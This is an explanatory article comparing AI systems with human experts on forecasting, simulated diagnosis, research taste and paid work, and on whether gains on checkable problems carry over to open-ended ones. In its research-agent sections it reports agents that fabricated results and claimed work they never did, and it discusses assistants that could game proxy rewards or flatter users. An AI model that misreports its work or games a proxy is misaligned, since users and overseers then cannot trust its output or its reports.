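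The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Given four chances, all five could solve every family at least once, so they were capable but inconsistent. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

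Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they favored failures that would surprise people. The questions therefore aren't a fair sample of easy tasks, and models probably make fewer mistakes on everyday requests.

People make mistakes on easy tasks too, especially when they are tired or bored. To find out whether a machine is more dependable than people, researchers would have to give both the same sets of related questions repeatedly and compare how often each gets every question in a set right. The most dependable machine might not be the one that solves the hardest problems.

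## How do machines compare with people in open-ended work?

Forecasting is the most strictly tested kind of open-ended work, because a forecast, such as one for next month's election, can later be checked against what happened without judging the forecaster's reasoning. Success is harder to establish in medicine, where a diagnosis can stay uncertain even after treatment, and in research, where an idea may take years to prove its worth. In paid work, success depends on whether the client is satisfied.

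### Forecasts that events settle

A forecast is usually a probability, and a single event can't show whether 70% was the right number. The forecasting website Metaculus compares two forecasters by the probability each gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability)

Suppose a team of professionals gives an event an 80% chance and a team of forecasting bots gives it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they score +41, because they gave that outcome 30% and the professionals gave it 20%. If 80% was the right probability, the bots lose an average of 2.6 points per question.

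Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes such a comparison, which the site ran in early 2026. Ten professionals, chosen for their excellent records, forecast 99 questions on subjects such as elections, company results and gasoline prices. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so no bot could join the team through luck on the shared ones.

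Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the professionals since 2024.

| Round | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −0.26 if the professionals gave a 60% chance to every outcome that occurred and the bots gave it 59.8%. By the same comparison, the bots' score in the second quarter of 2025 would correspond to a 49% chance.

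The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but a test of this size could easily miss a real difference between the two teams. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 70%, the professionals are right about the probability every time and the bots are always ten percentage points off. Even so, the standard error over 99 questions would be about 2.2 points, almost as large as the professionals' true lead of 2.6.

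The professionals also did better as individuals. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

The result was different in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, where AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won the Cup before. Metaculus calls it its most popular tournament for people, and bots can enter but can't win prizes, so the human entrants had at least as much reason to try.

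The Cup ranks individual entrants, and its order can change quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from August 20, when a bot was first with 661 points and people were second and third with 621 and 588. The final result shows that an AI system can win an open contest against strong human forecasters, but not that the same system would beat a team of professionals, who can correct one another's mistakes.

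ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market when the market overreacts to news, while a disciplined person can hold steady. It also reports that language models haven't equaled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

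On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) argues that a tie between AI and human forecasters on these questions may mean only that both did about as well as someone who copied the price. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had scored worse than the price they were shown. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of tests. An AI system and the median superforecaster forecast came closest.

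All of these results concern questions that events will settle fairly soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on such questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened, and if they win, a crash still wouldn't show that their victory had made one more likely.

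### Diagnosis in a simulated clinic

A doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because patients often recover anyway or go elsewhere. Researchers can avoid this problem by using past cases with established diagnoses.

Microsoft used such cases to test its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, who suggest diagnoses, debate them and choose what to do next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes an early version of the test. A doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case record reveals only the findings requested, and each test adds to the estimated cost. Another model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

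*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park, 2026) reports the results on complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes cases that are unusually difficult to diagnose.

| Cases | What the doctors could use | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | No reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| 304 complex cases | Textbooks and internet searches | 36% | 83% |
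| US emergency cases | Not stated | 47% | 80% |

On the complex cases, MAI-DxO was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors who couldn't look things up and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could. The smaller figure is the better guide, because a real doctor would look things up when faced with a baffling case. On the emergency cases, which are more typical of everyday medicine, MAI-DxO was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors.

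The doctors were general practitioners and general internists. As Park notes, specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle the complex cases in a hospital, and the study didn't include them. The study also compared a simulated panel with individual doctors. The result supports the claim that MAI-DxO is better than generalists working alone, but it doesn't show how MAI-DxO would compare with the people who normally treat such patients.

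Much of the improvement in MAI-DxO's accuracy came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added to it. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Microsoft tried models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimated cost of diagnosis was a third to a half of the doctors'.

Journal cases also don't test whether a doctor can recognize when nothing serious is wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with headaches have a dangerous illness. A system that catches all ten but also flags a tenth of the other patients would send 99 people for tests they didn't need. Journal cases can't reveal this fault, because every patient in them has a condition notable enough to publish. The emergency cases are a better check, but they still come from old records. Tests with simulated patients are limited too, because these patients answer clearly, never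 forget a symptom and can't get worse while waiting for a scan.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of that hospital's records, so good results there wouldn't show how well the system works elsewhere.

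### What happens to patients

Trials in working clinics have mostly tested AI as an assistant. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. But when the researchers later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

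Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large reduction in errors may have little effect on how many recover. A study would need many more patients, or patients with more serious illnesses, to detect a benefit.

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. The trial was large enough to measure a rare outcome, interval cancers, which doctors find between one screening and the next, often because the screening missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This showed that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening, but not that it was better.

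People made the final decisions in both studies, so the results are evidence about doctors working with AI. They can't confirm MAI-DxO's lead over doctors in the simulation.

### Choosing which experiments to run

A scientist has to decide which experiments are worth running before anyone knows the results, without the kind of known answer that a diagnosis can provide in medicine. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill, which it calls experimental taste, in people and AI systems.

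TasteVal consists of eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. For each problem, a person or an AI model acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The researcher then chooses the next experiment. Every researcher uses the same coder, so a model gains nothing from being a faster programmer. The coder isn't told whether the researcher is a person or a model.

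Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours of computing over 120 hours of real time. The models' thinking time was limited only by the 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the problems, many recently from organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

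The main score compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = computing the best expert needed / computing the model needed

If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 16, the multiplier is 2.5. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers from different problems using the geometric mean, so a doubling on one problem and a halving on another cancel out. A model with a multiplier of 8 on one problem and 0.5 on another would average √(8 × 0.5) = 2.

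Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone lowered its score only to 2.25. On the same seven problems, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 (interval 0.76 to 3.81), so it may not have been better than the experts.

The intervals are wide because results varied enormously between problems. But the baseline favored people, because it was the best of about three expert attempts per problem, while a model's score was the average of six attempts. If a model and three experts were equally good, the model would beat all three only a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5's result is therefore strong evidence that it was better than a typical expert in this test. Still, three experts are a small sample, and the best researcher in the field might do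 much better than any of them.

The multiplier measures how quickly models reach a given score, such as one that matches good human work, and excludes any improvement beyond it. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

People were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom gave up on an idea partway through.

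Neither the AI systems nor the experts invented much. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions by originality, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It also found none among the experts' solutions, 72% of which combined known methods. The test may be too short to reward a really new idea, which often does worse than established methods until someone has spent time refining it.

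TasteVal's researchers also got a score after each experiment, which real research often doesn't provide. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by hiding the scores and the scoring method on four problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in the baseline had seen their scores, so this comparison was unfair to the model, and four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Still, the result suggests some of the models' success depends on having a quick, reliable measure of progress.

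### Preferring a document or accepting a project

TasteVal's scores come from running the finished solution, but much paid work has no such measure. Two benchmarks from late 2025 used people's judgments instead, and their results gave very different impressions of what AI could do.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, supplied the files and produced their own solutions, which took about seven hours each on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human's work with a model's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human on 47.6% of tasks.

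The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The projects include animations, architectural plans and video games, and took the freelancers an average of 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched, the best system, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

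GPT-5 equaled or beat the professional on 38.8% of GDPval tasks but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects, so differences in models and tools can't explain most of the gap between the two tests.

The projects were longer and more varied, and many of them required a model to produce video or three-dimensional designs. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which suit language models better. The tasks also come with a clear description and the files the model needs, whereas on a real job, finding out what the client wants is often part of the work.

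Mistakes also count differently in the two kinds of judgment. A grader comparing two market reports may prefer the clearer one even if it contains a wrong figure, because the other report has faults too. A client who ordered a video with sound can't use a silent one, however good the pictures are. FrontierCode's blocking criteria are a similar standard for software.

Acceptance also sets a demanding human baseline. Freelancers had already completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, so the human success rate was 100% by design. If the researchers had assigned the same projects to new freelancers, some would have missed the deadline or misunderstood the client. GDPval sets a lower bar in this respect, since a model can win by beating one professional's imperfect attempt.

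The launch results are a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so those results are more useful for showing how much the method of judging matters than for estimating what today's systems can do. GDPval is more informative for a company that wants a first draft for an employee to check, while the Remote Labor Index is more informative for one that plans to send the work straight to a client.

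### How strong were the people?

The four kinds of work support very different claims, partly because the machines faced different groups of people.

| Work | Strongest human group tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A team of ten top professionals | Statistical tie on short-term questions |
| Directing AI experiments | The best of about three specialists per problem | Opus 5.5 faster when scores were available |
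| Diagnosis | Generalists with reference materials | MAI-DxO far ahead in simulation |
| Specified office tasks | One experienced professional per task | Best model close to even in 2025 |
| Complete freelance projects | The freelancer who had done the job | AI far behind in 2025 |

The strongest evidence that AI systems match the very best people comes from forecasting, because professionals with long records took part and real events decided the results. The Metaculus Cup was the only open contest that an AI system won outright, and it would take several such wins to show that AI systems are reliably better than the best human forecasters. TasteVal is evidence that AI systems are better than good specialists, but only within one field and on problems with quick feedback.

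GDPval put the best model of 2025 near the level of an experienced professional on well-defined tasks, but the Remote Labor Index shows that this level of performance didn't extend to whole projects. MAI-DxO has by far the largest lead over people, but only over generalists and with simulated patients. A fairer test would give specialist teams the same cases, then follow real patients to see whether the more accurate diagnoses made them healthier.

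## Will gains on checkable problems carry over to open-ended ones?

In late 2026 AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet people were still better at judging whether an experiment's result meant anything. Two developments could independently narrow that gap. Practice on checkable problems might also improve a system's other work, or developers might train systems directly on open-ended work, using rewards based on real-world results.

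### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

The best evidence that skill spreads comes from *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models only on zero-sum games. The games were tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, in which two players bet on a three-card deck. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move and earned a reward only for the final result. After 400 training steps, it took eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows average scores.

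| Model | Before | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

These models learned more from playing than from copying the expert games, which were 25,000 wins by a larger model. Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The trained model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. The researchers think it learned to exploit that one opponent. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50% because the opponent improved too.

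The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so when one model played both sides, Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that game and side. If the first player averages +0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

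To see which kinds of reasoning had carried over from games to mathematics, the researchers had another model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated an expected value in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

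The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the benefit may therefore be something that ordinary training also provides, such as the habit of reasoning at length before answering. Kuhn poker alone produced nine-tenths of Qwen3-4B-Base's improvement, which supports this explanation because a model can't learn much mathematics from a three-card game.

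All eight tests also have answer keys. SPIRAL is good evidence that skill transfers from one checkable task to another, but it didn't test writing, judgment or long projects.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training, using 16 tests covering mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others.

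The results behind the averages vary widely. DeepScaleR, trained only on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other areas. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model writes its own programming problems, gained 30.1 points in programming and lost 23.3 in other areas.

Those 18 models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge questions carried over to mathematics and programming, though not reliably from one knowledge subject to another.

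Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between tasks that require similar reasoning. The pattern held with a different training algorithm and a different starting model. But the main experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It may contain too little legal knowledge for better reasoning to help, so gains might carry over more widely in a much larger model.

### Long projects and judgment

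Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the largest models, whose developers train them on many kinds of task at once. Tests of finished systems can still show whether they are improving as quickly at open-ended work as at mathematics and programming.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. That length had been doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update with longer, more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

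*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, the "shadow evaluation." An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its work. The researchers, who include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For one, the agent had to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and for the other, it had to develop a fault detector for a type of neural network.

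The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. It did all the engineering without help, ran hundreds of experiments and noticed some of its own fabrications. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. According to Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the system settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own writing too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing unused.

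Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had written competing work on the same questions. Some outside researchers also think tighter controls around the model would have fixed part of the problem.

A larger test found similar weaknesses. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked nine leading agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers, in directions that scientists at US national laboratories had supplied from their own unpublished work. Each scientist listed the conditions that a follow-up must meet, and none of the 135 papers met all of its conditions. Some human drafts might also miss such a strict standard. But 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, which is harder to excuse. Most often, the agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

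Training on checkable problems may have helped the agents with the engineering part of research, which they did well. But their skill in mathematics and programming hasn't been enough to make them good at the rest.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

How far skill can spread depends partly on what the training adds. One view is that reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already had. The main evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

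1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 50%. Given 256 attempts, the untrained model would still solve it 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites a study which found that standard training improved single-attempt success but often didn't widen the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. An untrained model that never solves a problem gets no reward for it, so it learns nothing from the problems that most require new ideas. The paper argues that a better sequence of practice problems can get around this.

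Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much has to change. They tested a small model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its success rate rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token (a word or part of a word) wherever the two models' first choices differed.

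Replacing only about 4% of the tokens raised the success rate to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the untrained model start with "Alright", as the trained one did, achieved 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the fully trained model solved 61.4%, so training had made the model's attempts somewhat less varied.

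This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the ability was already there. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that makes the untrained model favor answers to which it already assigned a high probability, and it brought no consistent improvement on these problems. The few replaced tokens were ones the untrained model would rarely have produced, and each affected all the text that followed.

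*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities by making a model more reliable on the parts of a problem it can already solve. This is plausible because gains on each step multiply. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the proof about 12% of the time. In practice, the model has gained the ability to finish the proof, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

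On this account, the two sides disagree partly about what to call the same change. The account also suggests that skill should spread to the parts of a new task that training has exercised. Planning a research project, for example, involves working through cases and checking calculations, which mathematics trains. It also involves deciding which question is worth asking, and a system gets no practice at that if people always supply the questions.

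### Rewards taken from the world

Developers could apply reinforcement learning directly to open-ended work rather than rely on skills carrying over from checkable problems. The main obstacle is finding a suitable reward. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that expert ratings cap what a system can learn, because experts judge actions before seeing their consequences.

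They propose basing rewards on measured consequences. In their simplest example, an expert can read a cake recipe and predict whether the cake will be good, but someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was. Both are human judgments, but only the eater's can reward a recipe the expert would have dismissed. Rewards could also come from exam results, energy use, crop yields or the strength of a new material.

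A single measurement rarely captures what a person wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose which measurements count. A second neural network would turn a goal such as "help me learn Spanish" into a reward based on the user's exam results. If the user was dissatisfied, the network would change how it selected and combined the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning by the AI.

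Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" between closed problems with exact rewards and open-ended ones. They expect the next generation of agents to do better because they can use computers, act in the world and learn over months or years rather than in one conversation. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

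### Would it work for a health assistant?

Silver and Sutton give the example of an assistant that helps a user get fitter, with a reward based on resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Suppose experts recommend long walks, but short climbs would lower most people's resting heart rate more. A system trained on expert ratings would lose points for suggesting the climbs, while the assistant would gain points because its reward depends on the user's resting heart rate.

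But it would need a lot of data. If a plan takes eight weeks to show results, one user can try only six or seven a year, and things like stress or a cold also affect the heart. Suppose one plan lowers resting heart rate by two beats per minute more than another, and the change varies from person to person with a standard deviation of five. By the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 98 people on each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

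With a million users, this is easy, because they could complete 6.5 million trials a year, more than the games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Learning what suits one unusual person is much harder. If that person's results varied as much from trial to trial, the same comparison would take 30 years.

Silver and Sutton suggest that an assistant could use a model of the world to predict the effects of its advice, which would reduce the number of real trials. But that model is a kind of simulator, and errors in it would matter as they do for a racing drone trained in one.

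The measurements are also proxies. An assistant rewarded for a user's step count might keep them walking on a sore knee. The proposal is meant to correct this through the user's complaints, which could lead the second network to give steps less weight. This works for harm that the user notices, but not for slow damage that nobody feels. Users may also be satisfied with an assistant that mainly praises them.

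The proposal therefore looks strongest for goals that many people share and whose results appear within weeks. It is weaker when the outcome that matters, such as avoiding a heart attack, is decades away. Human judgment would still limit such an assistant, but less than an expert's opinion of each piece of advice would.

### Four other views

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" gives a reason to expect that practice before release will never be enough. The world is far larger than any system in it, and it contains many other people and machines that keep changing. No simulator can reproduce it all, so a system has to keep learning while it is in use. KataGo, for example, lost to the same ring attack again and again because its network was fixed and couldn't learn from the losses. But the drones that beat human champions learned in simulators that reproduced only the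 few parts of the world a race depends on.

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that developers should worry less about general ability. They reason that, with limited energy and computing power, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that spreads its effort over many. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks. Recent results fit their emphasis on learning speed better than their case for specialization. General language models now rank above purpose-built systems on a set of robot benchmarks, and general models have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

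The other two views conflict more directly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They think forecasts of explosive progress rely too heavily on tests of checkable work. Their first evidence is the two rejected NeurIPS papers, which can show a gap at one point in time but not that it is growing. TasteVal, the test of choosing experiments, is better evidence of a trend because the models' speed on it has improved much faster than the quality of their final results.

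In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) accepts that machines have done best at the most checkable parts of mathematics. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that they solved a famous prize problem without those abilities.

Patel also argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which an experiment can show. His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A researcher he consulted thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining known ideas. The human experts in TasteVal also mostly combined known methods.

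| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | Systems rewarded for measured results will overtake those trained on expert ratings | The measurements improve for years, but users are no better off |
| Javed and Sutton | Systems that keep learning in use will beat fixed ones | A fixed system stays ahead for years in a changing setting |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | For the same resources, specialized systems will win | General models keep beating purpose-built ones at equal cost |
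| Kapoor and colleagues | Agents will improve much more slowly at open-ended research than at checkable tasks | Experts start accepting agents' papers as quickly as test scores rise |
| Patel | AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and experts in every field by 2030 | Agents do most well-defined research tasks, but overall progress hardly speeds up |

Patel's evidence comes largely from inside the companies. Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. After three months at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That finding can't show whether progress on open-ended tasks has kept up.

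Other evidence from the companies is less favorable to Patel. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. The tasks that agents were forecast to complete 80% of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google reported. Part of that difference may come from the choice of tasks, since real work is messier than a benchmark. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

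Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. He and Kapoor's group therefore agree on much of what current systems can't do. They disagree about how much of AI research consists of problems that an experiment can settle, and whether someone still has to choose those problems well. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly as models improve. If agents can run every experiment but still can't write a paper that the original authors would accept, Patel's comparison with mathematics will look much weaker.
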